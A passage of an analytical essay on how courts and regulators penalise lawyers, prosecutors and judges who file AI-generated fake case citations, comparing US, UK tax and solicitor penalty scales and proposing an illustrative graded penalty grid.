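### Prosecutors and government lawyers

Rudy Renfer had worked for 17 years in the US Attorney's Office in eastern North Carolina when, in December 2025, he filed a brief that misquoted and misdescribed real cases. When his opponent pointed this out, Renfer said he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft. At a hearing on 10 March 2026 he read out an apology that did not mention AI and announced that he was leaving his job. He admitted using it only when the magistrate judge, Robert Numbers, took him through the errors one by one. Renfer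 said he had "panicked" on 22 December after saving another document over his draft, but the deadline was still eight days away.

Judge Numbers found that Renfer had acted knowingly. In his order in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, he reasoned that anyone who uses AI for legal research can now foresee invented material, so failing to check is no defence. He thought serious sanctions would normally follow, especially for someone in a position of public trust. But the Justice Department had reportedly fired Renfer the day after the hearing, and losing the job cost him far more than any usual fine. Numbers therefore imposed only a public reprimand, though he also urged courts to move beyond reprimands.

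If the aim is only to deter, it makes sense to count what a person has already lost. But this favours people who have an employer, because a lawyer who works alone, as many of those caught do, can't be dismissed and so would be fined for the same conduct. *Numbers* also mentioned a public defender who reported her own fake citations and whose judge simply let her correct them.

In Georgia, a prosecutor's fake citations got into a judge's ruling. Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years for murder and false imprisonment, had asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to draft the state's briefs and a proposed order denying the request, without checking the citations. The trial judge adopted much of her draft. According to the Georgia Supreme Court's *Payne v. State*, nine of the citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point.

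The Georgia Supreme Court set aside the ruling on 5 May 2026 and suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, as Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports. Her office had acted more than five weeks earlier. Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026) quotes a letter in which the elected district attorney, Tasha Mosley, said she had suspended Leslie and complained to the state bar. The majority also admonished Mosley, but one justice dissented on that point, arguing that the majority had gone "beyond what is necessary". Admonishing Mosley resembles making a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers, though a public reproach may matter more to an elected official than a fine would to a firm.

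The slowest case is in Nevada County, California, where prosecutors filed documents with AI errors in four cases in autumn 2025. One filing opposed Kyle Kjoller's petition for release from jail. Three of the eight cases it cited did not exist, and the office first called these "scrivener's errors", according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. An appeals court refused to look into sanctions. In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court sent the matter back and told the appeals court to make the office explain itself, as Horvitz & Levy report. The office then conceded that the errors had "all the markings" of AI hallucinations, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, an account by Kjoller's lawyers. In August, a year after his lawyers filed the petition, the appeals court decided to have a judge investigate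 before ruling on sanctions.

Madison Maxwell, who has since left the office, oversaw three of the four cases. She swore that her supervisor had urged prosecutors to use AI without any policy or training, and had then refused to let her report the errors and apologise straight away. Johnson (2026) notes in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* that Maxwell made this statement while arguing against sanctions on herself, so she had a reason to shift the blame. If her account is true, the supervisor deserves the heavier penalty. It would also show the limits of relying on employers to discipline their staff, because employers can also order staff to keep quiet about their errors.

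### Judges who sign false citations

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Henry Wingate's order had blocked enforcement of a Mississippi law, and Julien Neals's had allowed a securities lawsuit in New Jersey to continue. Between them, the orders misquoted state law, named people who were not in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

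Both judges admitted in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked, that their staff had used AI. Neals mentioned a law school intern and called the release of the draft "human error", according to Reuters (2025). Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity and that an early draft had gone onto the public record without the usual review. Wingate's explanation may well be true, but he only had to give it in a letter, while Renfer had to defend nearly the same explanation under oath.

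Wingate said he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk but did not say what it was. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* said neither judge was likely to be punished. Federal judges hold office for life, and only Congress can remove them.

Judges who sign a lawyer's draft without checking it also tend to receive only a general warning. In the California dog custody dispute, the appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 and reminded judges to verify the authorities in orders they sign. The commissioner who signed the order in that case has since become a judge, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026). North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor*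 (2026) reports that the Georgia justices in the Payne appeal likewise urged trial judges to review proposed orders.

India's Supreme Court has taken a harder line. A trial judge in Andhra Pradesh cited four precedents that an AI tool had invented in deciding a land dispute (Pandit and Zaffar, *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern*, 2026). The Supreme Court called this "misconduct" rather than a simple mistake and halted the proceedings, according to MLex's *India's top court flags 'misconduct'* (2026).

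### Does leniency towards judges weaken their authority?

Judges' own errors don't affect their legal power to sanction others, which comes from rules and statutes, but they may well affect how people respond to a sanction. Gezelius hypothesized that escalating penalties work best when people share the law's view of who is guilty. Paul Kimmel, who paid $2,900 for 29 false citations that persuaded nobody, could fairly ask why a judge should pay nothing for an error-filled order that stopped a state from enforcing its own law. Nobody seems to have tested whether such comparisons make litigants or lawyers less careful.

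There is a good reason not to fine judges. If politicians could punish them for drafting errors, they could use that power against judges whose rulings they disliked, and the inquiry into Wingate and Neals came from a senator. Parties can also ask a judge to correct an order, as the Mississippi defendants did, or appeal.

None of this justifies judges being less open than they require lawyers to be. In an order of 1 August, Wingate described his mistakes as "clerical", and he didn't disclose the use of AI until October. Judges have penalized lawyers more heavily for that kind of delay. He also removed the faulty order from public view so that nobody would cite it, although a copy survives as an attachment to a motion. He could have left it in place, marked as withdrawn, with an explanation, which would have embarrassed him somewhat but not threatened his independence. The federal courts'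 administrative office says judges are accountable for all the work they do with AI, but it declined to release its guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*.

### Does a licence lead to heavier penalties?

A licence makes heavier penalties possible, but employers and clients usually act first. Renfer lost his job about eight weeks before his reprimand, while licensing bodies took more than a year to discipline the two lawyers in Ontario and Victoria. These cases made the news, but errors that employers handle quietly go unreported, so the cases can't show how often unlicensed people escape punishment.

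The main advantage of a licence is that a penalty can follow the person to the next job:

| Occupation | Who acted | Penalty | Does it follow the person? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | Conference or arXiv | Rejected paper, or a one-year ban | The ban does |
| Consultant | Client | Partial refund | Only if the next client hears of it |
| Journalist | Employer | Dismissal | Through reputation |
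| Government lawyer | Employer, then a court | Loss of job, suspension or reprimand | Yes, if the licensing body acts |
| US federal judge | Nobody outside the judge's own office | New checks on drafts | No |

Licensing bodies also have to hear both sides, and they can impose penalties between a warning and the loss of a licence, as the regulator in Victoria did when it required supervised work. Employers tend to respond to publicity and may blame the most junior person.

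But licensing bodies can act only on what they hear about. California courts must notify the state bar of sanctions of $1,000 or more. A Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer for the insurer State Farm $999.99 over several motions with fake citations, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. The fine was one cent too low to require a report.

Doctors and accountants have licences too, but their work is harder for outsiders to check. An invented detail in a medical note may go unnoticed until another doctor relies on it. Expert witnesses are easier to catch because the other side has a strong reason to read their sources. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a 2025 case about Minnesota's deepfake law, a federal judge refused to consider evidence from a Stanford misinformation expert because his declaration cited articles that a chatbot had invented. The court could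 impose this penalty without involving a licensing body.

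## What would a workable scale of penalties look like?

Judges have mostly improvised their penalties for fabricated citations. Tax authorities and lawyers' regulators have long graded their penalties for careless and dishonest paperwork, and courts could borrow from their scales.

### Three scales already in use

The American Bar Association, the largest organisation of US lawyers, wrote standards for disciplining lawyers that Michigan's Supreme Court adopted in 2000. They ask which duty the lawyer broke, what he knew or intended, how much harm he caused or could have caused, and what else makes the misconduct better or worse. The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals (2026) weighs the same four factors. For false statements to a court, the usual penalties are:

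- Disbarment: the lawyer meant to deceive the court, and the harm was or could have been serious.
- Suspension: he knew that a statement or document was false, did nothing about it, and caused or risked some harm.
- Reprimand, in public: he was negligent in finding out whether it was false, and caused or risked some harm.
- Admonition, in private: he was negligent once and did little or no harm.

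A lawyer who files an invented case without checking it would normally receive a reprimand or an admonition. A lawyer who learns that the case is fake and keeps quiet faces suspension, generally for at least six months. Repeating similar misconduct usually raises the penalty by one step, from admonition to reprimand or from reprimand to suspension.

The UK tax authority, HMRC, uses percentages instead. Under Schedule 24 of the Finance Act 2007, a penalty is a share of the tax that an error put at risk. HMRC's *Penalties for inaccuracies in returns and documents* gives the ranges for most errors:

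| Fault | Taxpayer owns up first | Taxpayer owns up later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took reasonable care | None | None |
| Careless | 0–30% | 15–30% |
| Deliberate | 20–70% | 35–70% |
| Deliberate and concealed | 30–100% | 50–100% |

Suppose someone carelessly underpays his tax by £3,000 and admits it only when HMRC asks. The penalty starts at 30% of the unpaid tax and can fall by up to 15 points, depending on how fully he explains the error, helps to measure it and opens his records. If he earns 70% of that discount, the penalty falls by 10.5 points to 19.5%, or £585, on top of the £3,000 he owes. If he had forged an invoice to hide the error, the penalty would have been between £1,500 and £3,000.

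HMRC can suspend a penalty for carelessness for up to two years, on conditions that should prevent a repeat, such as keeping better records. It cancels the penalty if the taxpayer meets the conditions, and collects it if they break them or incur another penalty.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates English solicitors, sets fines by adding a score for conduct to a score for harm. Conduct scores 3 if it was intentional, reckless, grossly negligent, part of a pattern, or continued after the solicitor knew it was wrong, and 1 otherwise. Harm or the risk of harm scores 2, 4 or 6. The fine is a share of the person's annual income: 2–3% for a total of 3, 5–11% for 5, 16–49% for 7, and 65% or more for 9. A solicitor can reduce the fine by up to 40% by admitting the breach early, repairing the harm and cooperating.

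More serious cases go to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal. Under its *Guidance Note on Sanction* (2025), the Tribunal starts with the lightest sanction and moves to a heavier one only when the lighter one would not be enough. It can also put a suspension on hold while the solicitor works under restrictions, such as a ban on running their own practice.

| | American Bar Association | HMRC | SRA |
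| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels of fault | Negligent, knowing, intentional | Careless, deliberate, concealed | Less serious, more serious |
| Size of penalty | No fixed sums | Share of the tax at stake | Share of income or turnover |
| Owning up | One of 13 mitigating factors | Can cut a careless penalty to nothing | Part of a discount of up to 40% |
| Repeat | Usually one step up | Ignored, except that it triggers a suspended penalty | Conduct scores 3 instead of 1 |

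None of these scales has a separate level for recklessness, which is where many fabricated citations belong. The American Bar Association defines negligence as failing to heed a substantial risk, which covers some people who knew the risk. The SRA groups recklessness with intention. A lawyer who knew that chatbots invent cases and filed anyway could be classed as merely negligent under the ABA's scale but grouped with intentional wrongdoers under the SRA's.

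The SRA also gives harm more weight than seems right for citations. An honest mistake that does a lot of harm scores 7 and carries a penalty of at least 16% of a year's income, while a reckless one that does little harm scores 5 and carries at most 11%. Since harm depends largely on luck, it is a better guide to compensation than to the penalty. The person would make good the loss and pay the penalty on top, much as they would with unpaid tax under HMRC's scheme.

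### What HMRC wants to change

In *Reform of behavioural penalties* (2025), HMRC acknowledged that deciding how a taxpayer behaved can be slow and costly, and that its penalties ignore past behaviour. It also acknowledged that tailoring and checking the conditions of a suspended penalty takes a lot of staff time. Officials often have to take the taxpayer's word that he has met the conditions.

In July 2026 the government published HMRC's *Correction of errors*, a draft law that would make the system more like an enforcement pyramid. HMRC could send a taxpayer a notice of a suspected error. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, a taxpayer who corrects the error after a first notice in six years would pay no penalty for carelessness, but would lose that protection on a second notice. Anyone who learned of an error and did not take reasonable steps to correct it would count as having made it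 deliberately. JHA's *Proposal to create a statutory taxpayer obligation to correct errors* (2026) notes that the plan is meant for the 2026–27 Finance Bill and may still change.

The same limit would suit Rule 11's 21-day withdrawal period. Lay people may need more help with such notices. The tax charity LITRG wants HMRC to explain what counts as becoming aware of an error, and a litigant who gets a letter disputing a citation could be just as unsure whether the opponent is right.

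### An illustrative grid

The scale below is an illustration that combines these ideas, and no court or regulator uses it. At every level, the person withdraws the false citation and pays the reasonable cost of dealing with it, as far as they can afford to. Someone who took reasonable care faces no penalty.

| Rung | Licensed professional | Lay user | Intermediary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Recorded warning | Warning that explains how to check a case | Recorded warning |
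| 2 | Fine of 2% of annual income, suspended | Fine of five days' income, suspended | Fine of 0.2% of turnover, suspended |
| 3 | Fine of 5% of annual income | Fine of five days' income | Fine of 0.4% of turnover, or return of the fee |
| 4 | Supervised work | Judge's permission needed for each filing | Outside checks on a sample of its work |
| 5 | Suspension | Loss of the claim or defence | Temporary ban from the work |
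| 6 | Loss of licence | Contempt proceedings | Permanent ban from the work |

Supervisors and local counsel pay as individuals, so their fines come from the first column. A court can impose the penalties on the lower rungs itself, but would usually have to refer a professional to the licensing body for rungs 4 to 6.

The starting rung depends on role, history and fault:

| Role and history | Careless | Reckless | Bad faith |
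| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed, first lapse | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Licensed, repeat | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Lay, first lapse | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Lay, repeat | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Intermediary, first lapse | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Intermediary, repeat | 3 | 4 | 6 |

For the same fault, lay users start one step lower on the scale than licensed professionals. Intermediaries also start one step lower, but only for a first careless lapse. Their excuse is that they trusted someone else's work, and that excuse no longer holds once they have seen such trust prove misplaced or have ignored a warning sign.

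When someone lapses again after a warning, the warning can be used to treat the second lapse as a repeat or as reckless, but it should not be counted both ways. Similarly, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal does not treat a fact as aggravating if it has already used that fact to assess how serious the misconduct was. In the grid, a lay user who lapses again after one warning from a judge reaches rung 2 either way.

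A judge could then move the penalty up or down by one rung, giving reasons. Reasons to move down include reporting the error before anyone else notices it, or being a junior whose employer failed to supervise him. Reasons to move up include errors in several filings, a fake that ended up in a ruling, and blaming someone who was not responsible. The one-rung limit stops a long list of minor factors from outweighing the person's fault. The American Bar Association lists 24 aggravating and mitigating factors, and the grid would give little guidance to a judge who could add them up freely.

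### Four cases

A self-represented litigant who cites one invented case and promptly withdraws it starts on rung 1, because she is a lay user and this is her first careless lapse. If she spotted the fake herself, she moves down and receives no sanction. If her opponent told her about it, she gets a warning and owes him something for the time he spent searching for the case. Thomas Panas, who admitted his errors after his former wife challenged his brief, would also have stayed on rung 1, which is roughly how the California judges treated him.

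Paul Kimmel had already had one warning, which puts him on rung 2 of the grid, and his implausible explanations would move him up to rung 3, where the fine is five days' income. That is less than the $2,900 he was fined in Michigan, unless he earned more than about $212,000 a year.

**A lawyer who practises alone cites a fake case in a filing for the first time, then denies it.** If he filed it in late 2026 without opening the case, he was probably reckless, so he starts on rung 3. On an income of $90,000, he would be fined $4,500. The false denial moves him up two rungs to the bad faith column, where he faces suspension. The lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* and *Ko v. Li* each received six months. The increase is two rungs because the denial is a separate act with a higher degree of fault, and because a lawyer might think a one-rung increase was worth the risk.

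A penalty that rises so steeply after one lie also gives the liar a reason to keep lying. HMRC deals with this by rewarding disclosure even from people who have hidden an error. Similarly, a lawyer who retracts a denial before anyone disproves it could have the penalty reduced to supervised work. A judge would need evidence of the lie, since a lawyer who denies using AI may be telling the truth.

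**A law firm files a second fabricated citation.** The firm starts on rung 3 if it was careless and rung 4 if it was reckless. The penalty depends largely on what it did after the first one. If it promised that a named person would open every cited case and then let the practice lapse, it ignored a known risk. If that person did open the cases but missed one altered quotation, the firm may have taken reasonable care and so owe only compensation.

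Repeat lapses are harder to define for a firm than for a person. Suppose one filing in 1,000 contains fabricated material even in well-run firms. A firm that makes 5,000 filings a year will have about five lapses a year, while one that makes 100 will average one every ten years. Treating any second lapse as a repeat would punish the larger firm for its size. A fairer rule would count a lapse as a repeat only if it came from the same team as an earlier one or had the same cause.

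**A company advertises a legal research tool that never hallucinates.** The company is at fault for the claim even if no one has yet filed a fake citation because of it. The lowest error rate for such tools in the 2024 Stanford test was 17%, and even at that rate, a company that tried 20 questions would have a 98% chance of finding at least one error. A company that made the claim without trying that many was reckless, so it starts on rung 3. A company that had seen the errors and made the claim anyway acted in bad faith, and a consumer regulator could stop it from selling the product for legal research until it corrected the advertising.

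A customer who files a fake case produced by an AI tool is still subject to a penalty. A lawyer gets no reduction for believing the tool's advertising, because he could have looked up the case. A lay user who believed it could receive a penalty one level lower.

### If courts catch more fakes

The grid's fines are too low to deter a calculating lawyer today but would be adequate with better detection. In the worked example, skipping a check saves $900, and one unchecked filing in five contains a fake. Suppose a first reckless lapse costs the lawyer $6,500, made up of a $4,500 fine and $2,000 in compensation.

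| Share of fakes caught | Unchecked filings up to the first catch (average) | Money saved by then | Does the $6,500 outweigh it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50 | $45,000 | No |
| 30% | 17 | $15,000 | No |
| 70% | 7 | $6,400 | Just |
| 90% | 6 | $5,000 | Yes |

The detection rate also determines whether a record of past lapses is useful. At 10%, a lawyer who files two unchecked briefs a year is caught about once every five years. If the record expires after three years, each lapse caught will usually look like his first. At 90%, he is caught almost twice a year and would normally be placed under supervision by the second time.

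Higher penalties are one response to poor detection. HMRC charges up to 200% of the unpaid tax for concealed errors involving some foreign territories, twice the domestic maximum, because it found those errors harder to detect. More than 100 jurisdictions now regularly exchange account information. Many respondents to an official call for evidence thought this exchange was a better deterrent than the higher rates, which some said could discourage people from coming forward. This is only opinion, but it fits the research on the certainty and severity of penalties.

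Courts should therefore not multiply fines to make up for the fakes they miss, and should cut the fines on rung 3 if detection rises well above 70%. They should keep the penalties for bad faith, which punish lying and not just a missed check. An automatic check before filing would also gradually leave the careless column with no cases, since anyone who ignored its warning would be reckless.

### Would a scale tie judges' hands?

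A fixed scale can treat different cases alike. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal rejects detailed rules for individual cases as neither practicable nor appropriate, and the Colorado Supreme Court has stressed that the American Bar Association's standards are only a starting point. Both bodies still use written guidance because it gives them a baseline and requires them to explain departures from it. The grid's starting rungs serve the same purpose. A judge could remove a lawyer from a case over a first careless lapse, but would have to explain what made that case exceptional.

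Complexity is the more serious problem. The grid has 18 starting points, the same number as the ranges in HMRC's rules for income tax errors, which HMRC now wants to simplify. A judge dealing with one bad citation has less time than a tax inspector. The grid is easier to apply than its size suggests, because nearly all of it follows from starting a licensed professional on rung 2, 3 or 5 and moving by one rung for a lay user or a repeat. But deciding whether a person was careless or reckless would still be difficult with any table.

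### Why start at the bottom when everyone has been warned?

If publicity has already served as a first warning, as the High Court in England in effect decided for lawyers, a pyramid of penalties that begins with another warning wastes its lowest step. The conditions that make such pyramids work are also weak in court.

This argument is strong for lawyers but weak for lay people, because keeping up with the rules is part of a lawyer's job and a licensing body can reach all its members. On the grid, licensed professionals therefore start on rung 2, and most of those who skip the check now belong in the reckless column, which starts with a fine. The careless column is left for people who made a real but incomplete effort. The starting rung can rise as knowledge of the risk spreads, without anyone rewriting the scale.

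A general announcement does not count as notice to a self-represented litigant. Under HMRC's draft, a first-time taxpayer could correct an error without penalty, even though everyone knows that tax returns have to be right.

The suspended fine on rung 2 falls between a warning and an immediate fine. HMRC's experience suggests that tailored conditions are a burden, so courts could instead require everyone to file a copy of each case they cite until their suspension ends. A clerk can quickly check whether the copies are there. It is unknown whether a suspended fine deters as well as one that must be paid. HMRC worries that a caution, which has no immediate consequence, might lead to more mistakes.

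### Will penalties scare people away from useful AI?

Artigliere and Hamilton fear that harsh sanctions will discourage lawyers from using valuable tools. They quote Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, who thinks many judges have overreacted and compares missing an AI's error to missing a first-year lawyer's. According to Liu and colleagues, courts have recognised that lay people stand to gain the most from AI, so they have more to lose than lawyers if they give up on it.

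Whether a penalty discourages AI use depends mainly on whether it applies to people who check the output. Suppose AI saves a lawyer $2,000 on a brief and checking the result costs $900, leaving him $1,100 ahead. If one checked brief in 100 still contains a fake citation, courts catch 90% of fakes, and a sanction costs him $200,000 in career damage, then sanctions cost him an average of $1,800 a brief. He would be better off not using AI, even though he checks its work. If reasonable care is a complete defence, he keeps the $1,100, and heavy penalties for people who don't check encourage checking without discouraging AI use.

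The wording of Florida's new rule on citations includes no defence for people who took reasonable care. Even if it did, some lay people might not trust a court to accept that they had been careful enough. A mild first response to a mistake protects them best.

Penalties on toolmakers carry a similar risk, because driving the makers of specialist products out of business could leave users with less accurate general-purpose models. Demir cites research in which general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal questions, far more often than the specialist products. This is a reason to punish false advertising rather than every error.

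### Punishing the same person twice

A judge can fine a lawyer, a regulator can suspend them and an employer can dismiss them, all for a single brief. Existing scales handle this overlap differently. Under *Schedule 24 FA 2007*, HMRC reduces a penalty by the amount of any other penalty based on the same tax, and can't charge one for an error that has already led to a criminal conviction. The American Bar Association treats other penalties as a mitigating factor but gives no credit for compensation that a lawyer was forced to pay. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal takes costs orders into account when assessing what a solicitor can afford.

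The simplest solution is to deduct the earlier fine from the later one. If a judge has fined a lawyer $4,500 and the regulator would have fined him $7,200, he pays the regulator $2,700. Compensation should not count in this calculation, because it returns money to the person who lost it. Supervised work should not count either, because it protects future clients and is needed whether or not the lawyer has already paid a fine.

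Losing a job is harder to place on the scale. A judge can reasonably take it into account when deciding how much deterrence is still needed, as Judge Numbers did in Renfer's case. A regulator has less reason to, since a lawyer who loses one job can start another the following week.

### Small firms

Most of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were small, so any scale will mostly affect small practices. Fines based on income or turnover remove part of the unfairness, but a cap can bring it back, as the SRA's version shows. The SRA itself can fine a traditional law firm no more than £25,000. A fine of 0.4% of turnover reaches that limit at a turnover of £6.25 million, and a firm with a turnover of £100 million would pay only 0.025% of it unless the SRA referred the firm to the tribunal, which has no limit on fines.

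A sole practitioner could also pay two fines, one as an individual and one as a firm. On the SRA's scale, a reckless lapse that did little harm might cost him 8% of an income of £46,000 and 0.8% of a turnover of £80,000, or £4,320 in all. A partner in a large firm would personally pay only the fine on income. Courts and regulators should therefore fine a sole practitioner only once.

The heavier penalties are harder to adjust. A large firm can pass a suspended partner's cases to colleagues, but a sole practitioner's clients have to find someone else. Supervised work can have nearly the same effect if it means joining another firm, as it did for the solicitor in Victoria. If the lapse involved no dishonesty, a sole practitioner could instead have to pay a lawyer from another practice to open every case cited in his filings for a year. He could keep his practice open, and checking 30 filings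 would cost him $9,000 at the earlier example's price of $300 each, which assumes the checker receives copies of the cases.
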